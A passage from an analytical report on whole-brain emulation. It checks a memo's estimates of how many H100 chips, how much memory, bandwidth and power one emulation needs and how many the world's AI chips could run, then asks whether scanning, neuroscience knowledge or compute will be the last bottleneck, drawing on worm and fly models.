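The other saving is to store numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. This doubles the H100's ordinary arithmetic speed to about 130 trillion FLOP/s and shrinks the data. Sixteen bits preserve only about three decimal digits, which is enough for most properties of a synapse. That is too few for a neuron's voltage near the firing threshold, or for plasticity, where many tiny changes have to add up over time, so those numbers would have to stay at 32 bits.

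Dividing 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s by 25 gives 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, which takes about 9,000 H100s at the higher speed. The memo gives 5,000, apparently because it counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, once by halving the work and again by doubling the chip's speed. This mistake doesn't affect the final answer, because storing the synapses in memory takes more chips than either calculation gives.

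### Is bandwidth really solved?

On the memo's own inputs, bandwidth is about as tight a limit as capacity, although the memo concludes that bandwidth stops being a constraint once the simulation is event-driven. Every signal makes the chip read 32 bytes and write them back, so at one signal per synapse per second the traffic is about 11 petabytes a second. That would need fewer than 4,000 H100s running at full bandwidth, but the memo puts scattered reading and writing at only 10% to 30% of full bandwidth, which raises the number to between 12,000 and 36,000. At three signals a second, it rises to between 36,000 and 109,000, so bandwidth could be the tighter limit if the brain's average firing rate is higher than one per second.

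Calcium could make this worse. To save arithmetic, the memo suggests updating each synapse's calcium level 100 times a second instead of 10,000. Even if each update only reads and rewrites a single four-byte number, doing this for every synapse takes 136 petabytes a second, the full bandwidth of 45,000 H100s. If capturing the rapid rise in calcium requires 1,000 updates a second, that becomes 450,000 H100s. The memo says the faster rate would leave the number of chips unchanged, but it considers only the arithmetic. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 therefore depends on a learning rule that also lets the program wait until a signal arrives to calculate calcium levels. That may well be possible, since calcium decays between signals too, but it is an extra assumption.

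### What closes the gap to 20,000

The central figure of 20,000 H100s is lower than the stated memory requirement would suggest. According to the memo's main text, an emulation has to hold 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse data, and this sets the number of chips. At 80 billion bytes per chip, it would need 38,000 to 63,000 chips. The central estimate is lower because, according to the appendix, it assumes that the builders delete a large share of the synapses.

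| What the memory holds | Petabytes | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| All synapses, no long-term plasticity, 32-bit numbers | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| All synapses with plasticity, 32-bit numbers | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| The same, with 16-bit numbers except for plasticity | 4.4 | 55,000 |
| The same, with some plasticity data also shortened | 3.5 | 44,000 |
| About 40% of synapses deleted (central case) | 2 | 25,000 |
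| About 70% of synapses deleted (optimistic case) | 1 | 12,500 |

The memo rounds the last three rows to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. Fitting an emulation into exactly 20,000 H100s would require deleting a little over half of its synapses. The shares in the table assume that memory falls in proportion to the number of synapses.

Deleting the weakest synapses might hardly change how the network behaves, because a few synapses are very strong and a great many are weak. The memo considers removing 50% to 90% of synapses, but says that nobody has validated this for biologically detailed brain simulations. Its main text is a little misleading because it says deletion might push the cost below 10,000 to 40,000, when the lower part of that range already relies on deletion.

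The memo estimates that describing one synapse takes about 100 bits, including which neurons it connects, how strong it is and where it sits on the cell. For a whole brain, this comes to about 2 petabytes. The fast memory of 20,000 H100s holds 1.6 petabytes, so it couldn't store even this compact description of the wiring, let alone the changing quantities the program needs to run.

Deleting weak synapses is especially risky for an emulation of a particular person. An emulation missing half its synapses might still talk and move normally but have lost many of that person's memories, or connections that later learning would have strengthened. Tests over a few seconds of activity wouldn't reveal either problem. So, as with the choice of level, the first emulation may have to keep more synapses than later ones.

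So 20,000 H100s is a reasonable figure for an emulation that has already been successfully simplified to some extent. For a first emulation that can learn and keeps all its synapses, 44,000 to 68,000 is more realistic, even if event-driven simulation works as hoped. Estimates of how many emulations could be run would then be two to three times too high if they assume 20,000 H100s each.

Newer chips reduce the number of processors an emulation needs, but not the amount of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 billion bytes of memory, so about 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes and about 19,000 could hold 5.4 petabytes. Memory is also the constraint for a mouse brain, which they estimate needs 1 to 2 terabytes. They think a single Blackwell Ultra can do the arithmetic fast enough, but holding the model would take four to seven.

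### When memory stops being the limit

Memory determines how much hardware an emulation needs only if fairly simple neurons are good enough. An emulation that needs 44,000 H100s for their memory also gets 3 to 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, depending on the precision, and its five-compartment neurons use only about a tenth or a twentieth of that. The builders could therefore use between 50 and 100 compartments per neuron without adding hardware. After that, arithmetic becomes the limit. A model with ten thousand compartments per neuron, as in the roadmap's level 5, would need about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, or about 9 million H100s, if each compartment took the same amount of computation. The workshop's disagreement about levels therefore affects the hardware requirement mainly at the fine end of the scale.

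Extra detail that takes up memory would immediately raise the cost. The roadmap's tenfold increase for modelling glia in detail looked tolerable when arithmetic seemed to be the main limit, but with memory as the limit, it could require ten times as many chips.

The network between the chips mostly affects how fast an emulation can run, because all the chips must finish a step and exchange signals before any can begin the next. In real time, a step lasts 100 microseconds. In the memo's central case, each of 20,000 H100s simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic, which leaves plenty of time for communication. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which is still feasible according to the memo. At ten times real time, it lasts 10 microseconds, less than the arithmetic alone requires. More chips could shorten the arithmetic, but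 at 100 times real time a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

AI Impacts has proposed comparing brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. It measures both in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a test of how quickly computers can search large networks of linked points. If neurons are the points and synapses are the links, each signal that crosses a synapse is one traversed edge. With 170 trillion synapses and one to three signals a second through each, a human brain performs at about 1.7 to 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. This method avoids estimating how many operations it takes to simulate a synapse, which is one of the most uncertain inputs to any estimate in FLOP/s. But a high score on the test doesn't mean that a machine has enough memory to hold a brain, or that it can keep the simulated cells synchronized.

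No one can yet say with much confidence what the network would cost. Zanichelli and colleagues left connection speed out of their hardware comparison because it depends on the machine's details and on having an accurate connectome. The connectome shows which neurons communicate most, and storing those neurons together would keep most messages on a single chip. How far this is possible depends on how tangled the brain's long-range wiring turns out to be.

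### Why Carlsmith's figure is so much lower

Discussions of AI often use a much smaller number for the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate ranges from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s and centres on about 10<sup>15</sup>, which fifteen H100s can reach in ordinary arithmetic. If an emulation needed only 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a given amount of hardware could run more than a thousand times as many emulations as the memo's central estimate allows.

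But Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software. Such software could work in a completely different way from a brain, and it wouldn't have to contain anyone's memories or reproduce a particular person's individual neurons and synapses. An emulation has to do both, which is also why it needs so much memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, less than one hundredth of a byte for each synapse in a human brain.

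The two approaches are closer on arithmetic than they first appear. At one signal per synapse per second, a brain handles 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second, and at about six operations per signal, the total is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The event-driven model uses 100 operations per signal and then adds far more for its detailed neurons. So part of the difference comes from how much of the biology a researcher thinks matters to the brain's computation. A researcher could accept Carlsmith's figure for the computation that matters and still need a thousand times more to copy a brain if nobody has identified which parts perform it.

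The memo discusses distillation as one way emulations might later approach the lower figure. Researchers could run a full emulation and train a smaller artificial network to imitate it. This would take the least compute if the brain divides neatly into regions, because the small network could then learn from the signals going in and out of each one. Learning from the person's outward behaviour alone would be much slower. The memo's guess is that a moderate amount of compute would be enough to imitate the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. It expresses much less confidence about imitating how their beliefs and memories would develop over years, since the training data might have to include years of the emulation's life.

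Distillation can't increase the number of emulations at first, because it needs a working emulation to train on. A distilled copy also might not count as an emulation. If it gives the same answers as the person but reaches them by different internal steps, it is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

### What existing simulations have managed

Hardware is no longer a serious obstacle to small simulations. A single GPU can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Simulations of larger brains have had to be either less than full size or less detailed.

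The Blue Brain Project, a long-running effort to model rat cortex, prioritized detail. Its most significant recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres and has 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, each made of many compartments. A human brain has about 12,000 times as many synapses and 20,000 times as many neurons. The model includes short-term plasticity, and its spontaneous activity resembles that of living tissue. But the researchers generated its wiring instead of copying it from a scan of an animal. They created the neurons' shapes by computer, connected cells wherever their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the density matched experiments. They also had to approximate the input from distant parts of the brain.

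A 2020 model of mouse visual cortex by Billeh and colleagues saved effort by mixing levels of detail, with about 52,000 detailed neurons in the middle and 179,000 point neurons around them to prevent odd effects at the edges. Researchers could compare its responses to moving patterns with recordings from real mice, and later experiments confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But a follow-up study found that the currents in different layers of the model didn't match the recordings until the researchers changed the strengths of its connections and added feedback from other areas. This matters for cost estimates because a model can get firing rates about right and still need changes its builders hadn't planned for.

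The Fudan simulation was designed for size, and its wiring was too coarse to contain anyone's memories. It ran 120 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs. If its speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, running it in real time would take about 1.7 million of them. Large programs rarely scale that well, so the true number would probably be higher.

That is much closer to the range of 400,000 to 1 million H100s for a program that updates everything at every step than to the 20,000 for an event-driven one. The comparison is loose, since an H100 may be considerably faster than the GPUs in the Fudan machine. But to match the memo's central figure, each chip would have to do about 84 times as much as the Fudan chips did, counting only simulated neurons and speed, while also running more complicated neurons and adding plasticity. Faster chips will supply part of that improvement. The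 rest would have to come from event-driven programs running across tens of thousands of processors, and the only published benchmarks for such programs cover networks on a single GPU.

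## How many emulations could today's computers run?

All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations in real time, using the memo's figure of 20,000 H100s per emulation. Under other estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, the number ranges from a few dozen to a few thousand. If emulation requires more detailed models, the chips could not run even one in real time.

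### The stock of AI chips

The 2026 memo took its hardware figures from the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast started from 10 million H100-equivalents and multiplied the stock by 2.25 every year, reaching 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.35 to the yearly growth, and making more of them contributes a factor of about 1.65. Dividing the forecast stock by 20,000 gives the memo's emulation counts.

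| End of | H100-equivalents, forecast | Emulations on all of them | Emulations on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

Sales have kept up with the forecast so far. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. The total had tripled during 2025, so roughly 13 million were sold that year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At that pace, designers would sell another 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. If four-fifths of those are running, as at the end of 2025, a little over 40 million would be in use, almost exactly the memo's figure.

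That is a projection, but a second method gives a similar result. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li puts the growth in eight-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million.

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The data omit smaller manufacturers and don't account for retired chips, though retirements probably matter little because most of the stock is under two years old. Even if the total were off by up to a factor of 1.5, the estimate of 2,000 emulations would only move to between 1,300 and 3,000.

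Ordinary computers, phones and games consoles would add a lot of processing power, but an emulation could hardly use it. The memo's program exchanges signals between processors every 0.1 milliseconds, and light in an optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres in that time. (The limit is looser for signals between distant parts of the brain, which take several milliseconds to arrive in a living brain.) An emulation running in real time therefore has to fit in one data centre, or a few close together.

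The largest data centres could each run a few dozen emulations. In August 2024 the largest, according to Epoch AI, was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents, enough for four emulations. The New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 700,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, enough for 35. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

One per cent of the stock is an arbitrary share, although the memo calls it generous. Five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, an average of 14% each. A company with that share at the end of 2026 would own enough chips for about 280 emulations, 14 times as many as one per cent of the stock could run. Its board could decide to run them all if it gave up its other uses for the chips.

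### Counts by cost and by level

The count of 2,000 rests on the memo's central estimate of the cost. Other assumptions about the same five-compartment model give quite different counts.

| Assumption | H100s per emulation | Emulations on 40 million | Emulations on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program updates every synapse at every step | 900,000 | 44 | 0 |
| Event-driven, all synapses kept, 32-bit numbers | 68,000 | 590 | 5 |
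| Event-driven, all synapses kept, shorter numbers | 44,000 | 910 | 9 |
| A little over half of synapses deleted (memo's central figure) | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| About 70% of synapses deleted | 12,500 | 3,200 | 32 |

The more realistic range for the first emulations is 590 to 910, because their builders won't know which synapses they can safely delete. If event-driven programs scale badly, even that range is too high, and one per cent of the world's chips might not run a single emulation in real time.

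The levels in the 2008 roadmap give a much wider range. Each H100 provides 67 trillion FLOP/s and 80 billion bytes of memory, so 40 million of them provide 2.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s and 3.2 million terabytes. That total computing speed is nearly double the higher of Grace's two figures for all the world's hardware in 2016. The next table divides these totals by Sandberg and Bostrom's requirements for each level.

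| Level | Emulations the arithmetic allows | Emulations the memory allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 million | 64,000 | 64,000 in real time |
| 4 | 2,700 | 400 | 400 in real time |
| 5 | 0.27 | 320 | One at about a quarter of real time |
| 6 | 0.00027 | 3 | One at about 0.03% of real time |
| 7 | 0.00003 | 0.3 | None fits in memory |

Recalculating the printed totals from the roadmap's own inputs changes two of these results. Level 4 then needs ten times the printed amount of arithmetic, so arithmetic becomes the tighter limit and the count falls from 400 to about 270. Level 5 needs a tenth of the printed amount, so the chips could run two emulations in real time instead of one at a quarter speed.

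The level 5 result is also unrealistic because it treats chips on several continents as one machine. Even on the lower requirement, one emulation at that level would need 15 million H100s in the same place to run in real time. A site with 700,000 H100s could run it at about a twentieth of real time, or a two-hundredth on the printed figure. Distance would be less of a problem at level 6, where the emulation would run at 0.03% of real time. Each simulated second would take just over an hour, and each 0.1-millisecond step would take more than a third of a second, long enough for a message to cross an ocean and come back.

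At level 5 and above, the chips run out of processing power long before they run out of memory, so more emulations could run if each ran more slowly. The world's chips could hold 320 level 5 emulations at once, each running about 1,200 times slower than real time. By the printed figures, slowing down level 4 emulations would not make room for more, because the memory is already full.

### How approximate the conversion is

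All these counts treat an H100-equivalent as an actual H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by eight-bit operations, of which an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion a second. That is about thirty times its speed in the ordinary arithmetic that a brain model needs. The ratio differs for other chips, so the conversion to ordinary FLOP/s is approximate. The conversion to memory is also approximate.

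The memory figure is probably too low. Epoch AI's sales table counts an H200 as one H100, although it has 141 billion bytes of memory instead of 80 billion. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China, counts as 0.15 of an H100 but has slightly more memory. If the average were 120 billion bytes per H100-equivalent, every count that depends on memory would rise by half.

Li's comparison also suggests that memory has improved faster than the unit shows. It uses both eight-bit operations and an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. The index depends on memory capacity, memory bandwidth and communication between chips, which are also the main constraints on an emulation. It grew 4.6-fold while eight-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 scores eight times as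 high as an H200 on the index, a much bigger lead than it has in eight-bit operations.

However, the number of emulations can't simply be multiplied by the growth in this index. The index includes gains from arithmetic on very short numbers, which is too imprecise for a neuron's voltage. It also measures theoretical performance, and when Epoch checked it against a real language model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted rate.

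The memo's estimates of event-driven speed also come from experience with GPUs, but Nvidia's chips make up only about two-thirds of total computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Much of the rest is Google's and Amazon's own chips, which are even more specialized for multiplying large tables of numbers. If brain models ran badly on all non-Nvidia chips, the central count would fall from 2,000 to about 1,300.

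### What a million emulations would take

A million emulations at 20,000 chips each would need 20 billion H100s, 500 times the 40 million in the forecast. Even if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost seven years to become that large.

Today's chips could run a million emulations only if each fit on 40 H100s, which together provide 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic and 3.2 terabytes of memory. If only one per cent of the chips were available for emulation, the million emulations would have to share 400,000 chips, and each would get less than half of an H100.

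Today's computers may have enough computing power to run brain emulations. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, 40 million H100s would run 2.7 million brains, and his full range gives 27,000 to 270 million. But these figures are for software that matches the brain's abilities, and such software needn't contain anybody's memories.

Memory is the harder requirement. A compact description of one person's synapses takes about 2,000 terabytes, so fitting it into 3.2 terabytes would mean compressing it by a factor of more than 600, to about one bit for every seven synapses. Some compression must be possible, because brains have a lot in common. According to the memo, builders might infer part of the wiring from a person's genome or from scans of other people, but a vast amount of it probably comes from a lifetime's experience. Nobody has measured how much of that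 a person could lose and remain recognisably the same.

Running many copies of one person would save some memory. In the roadmap's level 4 model, four of each synapse's eight bytes record which neuron it leads to. Copies running on the same chips could share those four bytes while their wiring stayed the same, and store only their changing states separately. This could at best double the number of copies, far short of a factor of 500, and the saving would gradually disappear as the copies learned and grew different connections.

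People who expect millions of emulations at once may be thinking of something closer to today's AI systems. The memo estimates that one copy of a leading language model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so 40 million H100s could run between 2.5 and 5 million copies. This is possible because a language model fits in about a terabyte. To run in such numbers, an emulation would have to be almost as small, which would mean drastically simplifying the brain model or distilling it into an artificial network. Both would come after the first working emulation.

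### Copies or speed

Spare hardware could in principle run more emulations or run each one faster, but speed soon reaches the memo's limit of about five times real time. At that speed, an emulation would live through a year in about ten weeks.

Even five times real time may be optimistic for the memo's central case, because the estimate of 11 microseconds of arithmetic per step assumes 16-bit numbers throughout. At 32 bits, the arithmetic would take 22 microseconds. A step at five times real time lasts only 20, so the emulation would have to run more slowly. Arithmetic would limit an emulation that kept all its synapses less, because its neurons would be spread over at least twice as many chips.

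Memory bandwidth sets a similar limit on speed, regardless of the number of chips, as long as synapse data fills their memory. If each synapse receives one signal a second, the program has to read and rewrite everything in memory once for each second of emulated time. For an H100, that means moving 160 billion bytes. At the memo's rates for scattered reading and writing, the chip can move 300 to 900 billion bytes a second, enough to run at two to six times real time. With three signals a second, the range falls to 0.6 to 1.9 times, so the emulation might run slower than real time.

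Below these limits, running the emulations faster requires no extra chips, because in the memo's central case the chips would otherwise be idle for most of each step. If all 2,000 emulations could run at five times real time, they would do as much thinking as 10,000 people.

Beyond the limit, running emulations faster means running fewer of them. Suppose the builders gave each emulation 40,000 chips instead of 20,000. On the memo's assumptions, the arithmetic would take 5.5 microseconds, leaving 4.5 for communication at ten times real time, which might just be enough. But the world's chips would hold 1,000 emulations at ten times real time instead of 2,000 at five, so the total amount of thinking wouldn't change. No number of chips would make a hundred times real time possible, because extra chips don't shorten the time a message takes to cross the network.

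Copies don't face this problem because they don't have to exchange signals at every step, so they can run in different cities. A large surplus of today's kind of hardware would therefore run many emulations at roughly human speed much more easily than one emulation at a thousand times that speed.

### Electricity

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 needed to run one emulation would draw up to 14 megawatts. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch, because its servers, cooling and other equipment also need power. That brings the total to about 28 megawatts per emulation, or 28 gigawatts for a thousand. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the emulation would use about 1.4 million times as much power.

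As a rough check, the New Carlisle site has about 1.1 gigawatts for its 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a thousand emulations would need 31 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the consumption of those 15 million at over 10 gigawatts, which implies at least 13 gigawatts per thousand emulations. Newer chips lower the average power per H100-equivalent by doing more eight-bit operations per watt, but an emulation benefits only to the extent that they also hold more memory per watt.

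Newer chips hold more memory, so about 5,600 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips match the total memory of 20,000 H100s. At 1,400 watts per chip, doubled to account for the rest of the data centre, one emulation would draw about 16 megawatts and a thousand would draw 16 gigawatts. Actual consumption might be lower, because these ratings are maximums and an event-driven program leaves much of each chip idle. An emulation that kept all its synapses would draw more, between 62 and 95 megawatts on H100s.

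Epoch puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025 in the tens of gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State. A thousand emulations on H100s would need a similar amount. They wouldn't need new power stations if they replaced other work on chips that already had a power supply. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, powering one emulation would cost $2,800 an hour, far less than the $40,000 an hour it would cost to rent its chips.

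## Which is likely to arrive last: scanning, understanding or computing power?

Knowledge of how neurons work, and especially how they change with experience, seems more likely to arrive last than scanning or computing power. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and scanning facilities to hold emulation back, but in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a shortage of experimental data was the more basic limit on brain models. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of their work, neither hardware nor algorithms are the main barrier to better models.

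These conclusions contradict each other less than they seem. Sandberg and Bostrom were forecasting which requirement for human emulation would be met last. Zanichelli and colleagues mostly looked at models of worms, fish and flies that people can build now. A laboratory that can't collect enough data on a fly today might have plenty of data in thirty years but be short of computing power. The 2025 finding is therefore good evidence about what limits these models now, but weaker evidence about which requirement will be met last.

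### What changed after 2008

Computers improved roughly as expected. In 2008, a billion dollars bought a hundredth of the computing power in the printed level 4 requirement. In 2026, it buys more than twice the requirement if an H100 costs half as much as a Rubin processor, though the arithmetic is less precise.

Mapping the brain's wiring also became much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome, or complete wiring map, cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. In 2008, interpreting the images was a bigger obstacle than collecting them. AI software has since cut the most important tracing errors at least tenfold, and checking its output now costs about as much as taking the images.

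Recording of living brains also improved about a hundredfold, measured as the number of neurons recorded times the sampling rate. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling single cells apart. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. In mice they reach about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, in which neurons glow as calcium enters them. It usually takes one to thirty pictures a second, too few to catch each electrical pulse, and a session lasts minutes or hours.

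Hardware also looks less scarce because the 2025 team's models are much coarser than the roadmap's level 5. If five compartments per neuron turn out to be too few, computing power becomes a concern again.

### Who pays for progress

Computers improve whether or not anyone wants emulations, but microscopy and image processing depend on research grants and a few specialised uses. Some tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or working out from a picture what a synapse does, matter to hardly anyone except people who want to emulate brains. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these tasks the hardest to forecast, because few people work on them and little else drives progress.

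Far more money is spent on computing hardware than on basic neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that basic neuroscience received roughly $0.5 billion a year worldwide over the past twenty years. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of its Vera Rubin systems in a single quarter of 2026, forty times that annual funding. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that the brain emulation field has more than 5,000 members, even counting people in neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

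A well-funded project that is short of microscopes or processors can buy more of them. Sandberg and Bostrom expected investment to do much less to close gaps in understanding, because discoveries can't be bought on demand.

That now seems a little too pessimistic, because many of the gaps in the 2025 report are measurements that researchers already know how to make. In 2023, for example, Haspel and colleagues proposed to stimulate the worm's neurons systematically and work out how each one turns inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The summary puts the cost of emulating a brain with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small sum for the computer industry. Even so, a field this small can't spend a sudden billion dollars well, because it would first have to train people, and some experiments take months at any budget.

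### Scanning a human brain

By autumn 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain, and reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

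The two main ways to scale this up are electron microscopy and expansion microscopy. Electron microscopes image very thin slices of tissue, and the fastest sustain a rate of 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to many times its width, so that the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. An advanced version, LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. Other light microscopes already collect voxels 56 times faster, though not yet at the necessary resolution.

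The table converts these speeds into microscope-years, the work one microscope does in a year of continuous running. The figures are for electron microscopes at the top of their speed range, with voxels 10 nanometres wide, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope-year | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
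| Electron microscopy | 6.3 | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 1.3 | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with the faster optics | 75 | 7 | 16,000 |

At $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $4 billion and scan a human brain in a year. Running 4,000 of them for four years would do the same for $1 billion. However, both estimates assume a combination of resolution and speed that nobody has demonstrated. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, separate groups have shown either enough resolution to trace mouse neurons or enough speed to image a whole mouse brain. If the two were easy to combine, seven microscopes could map a mouse brain in a year. The figure of 16,000 is best read as a target, and a mouse connectome made this way would be the first real sign that it is within reach.

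Microscopes are only part of the cost. Technicians would have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks. If each block took an hour and a half to handle, the work would occupy 900 people for a year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression they report, 128-fold, reduces this to about 20 million terabytes. Storing that much for a year at $20 per terabyte per month would cost nearly $5 billion, more than the microscopes. A project could avoid some of the storage cost by deleting images once it had traced the neurons in them, but then it couldn't return to the images if it had missed something.

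Estimates based on the price per neuron are less optimistic. The zebrafish projects cost $100 per neuron, and at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion and a mouse brain $7 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* includes a trend line that falls towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the cost of a human brain down to $86 billion. This differs from the $4 billion estimate partly because the two include different things, and partly because so little is known about scanning at this scale.

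Still, scanning has an advantage over studying living brains, because preserved tissue doesn't move or deteriorate quickly, so a project can take as long as it likes and add microscopes to go faster. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping a mammal's brain difficult but not fundamentally limited, whereas recording every neuron in a living mammal may be physically impossible.

A complete human scan may well be one of the last steps, because nobody will spend billions on it until an emulated mouse works. The scan would add a few years between solving the scientific problems and running the first human emulation, but it wouldn't be the main obstacle.

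### How neurons respond and how they change

Standard equations describe fairly well how neurons respond over milliseconds and how their synapses adjust over the next few seconds. Researchers can check the equations against recordings from living cells.

Learning happens more slowly, as synapses change their strength over minutes and hours, and the brain grows some connections and removes others over days and weeks. These changes depend on chains of enzymes, on genes switching on and off, and on the cell making new proteins. Researchers have fitted equations to some of these changes under particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but nobody knows how well the equations hold during an ordinary day of seeing, walking and talking.

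This is hard to find out because the methods that show synapses in fine detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to look at the same synapse again later. Neurons in a dish are easier to observe repeatedly, but they live in very unnatural conditions.

One way around the problem is to grow many similar neurons, stimulate each in a known way, and preserve them at different times to see what has changed. At perhaps $100 per measurement, a million measurements would cost $100 million, which is small compared with the cost of a human scan. A hundred million would cost $10 billion. There is little basis for estimating how many would be needed, since nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, so each round of experiments is slow.

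Mistakes in the rules for learning could do more harm than missing connections. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. But modest chemical changes throughout the brain can alter memory and mood. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and so does a night without sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally for an hour but become a noticeably different person over a month.

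Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, make the task larger. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 and thought an emulation would probably have to model all their interactions, which they called a sizeable challenge. That is hard to reconcile with their view that neuroscience could proceed more or less as usual.

### What the worm models show

The worm *C. elegans* is the nearest thing to a test of which capability comes last. Scanning and computing power are both largely in place for it, since its wiring diagram is forty years old and an ordinary computer can handle its 300 neurons. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, but nobody has yet succeeded.

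BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is among the most complete attempts. It models 136 of the worm's neurons, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. These neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, which crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. But the team could check only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real cells. They adjusted the synapses until the activity of the whole network looked right, and the model can't learn.

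Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks can predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Their errors shrank as the data grew, and from this trend Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, since it wouldn't reproduce the causes of the activity.

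One difficulty is that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out some signals. Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm has more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation yet includes them. Individual worms also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, so researchers would ideally record and scan the same animal, but they have hardly ever done so.

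The problem may be worse in worms than in other animals. Many worm neurons use gradual voltage changes instead of pulses, and they rely unusually heavily on chemicals outside the synapses. They are also so small that they are hard to record from. Progress has been slow partly because little has been spent on the problem. But neither a missing wiring diagram nor a shortage of processors can explain the failure to emulate worms.

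### Has anyone emulated a fly?

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium completed a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to build a model of the whole brain from very simple neurons. The model leaves out differences in the cells' shapes, yet it correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Lappalainen and colleagues had similar success with the fly's visual system. These results are the best evidence so far for the idea that wiring and simple neurons are enough to predict much of what a brain does.

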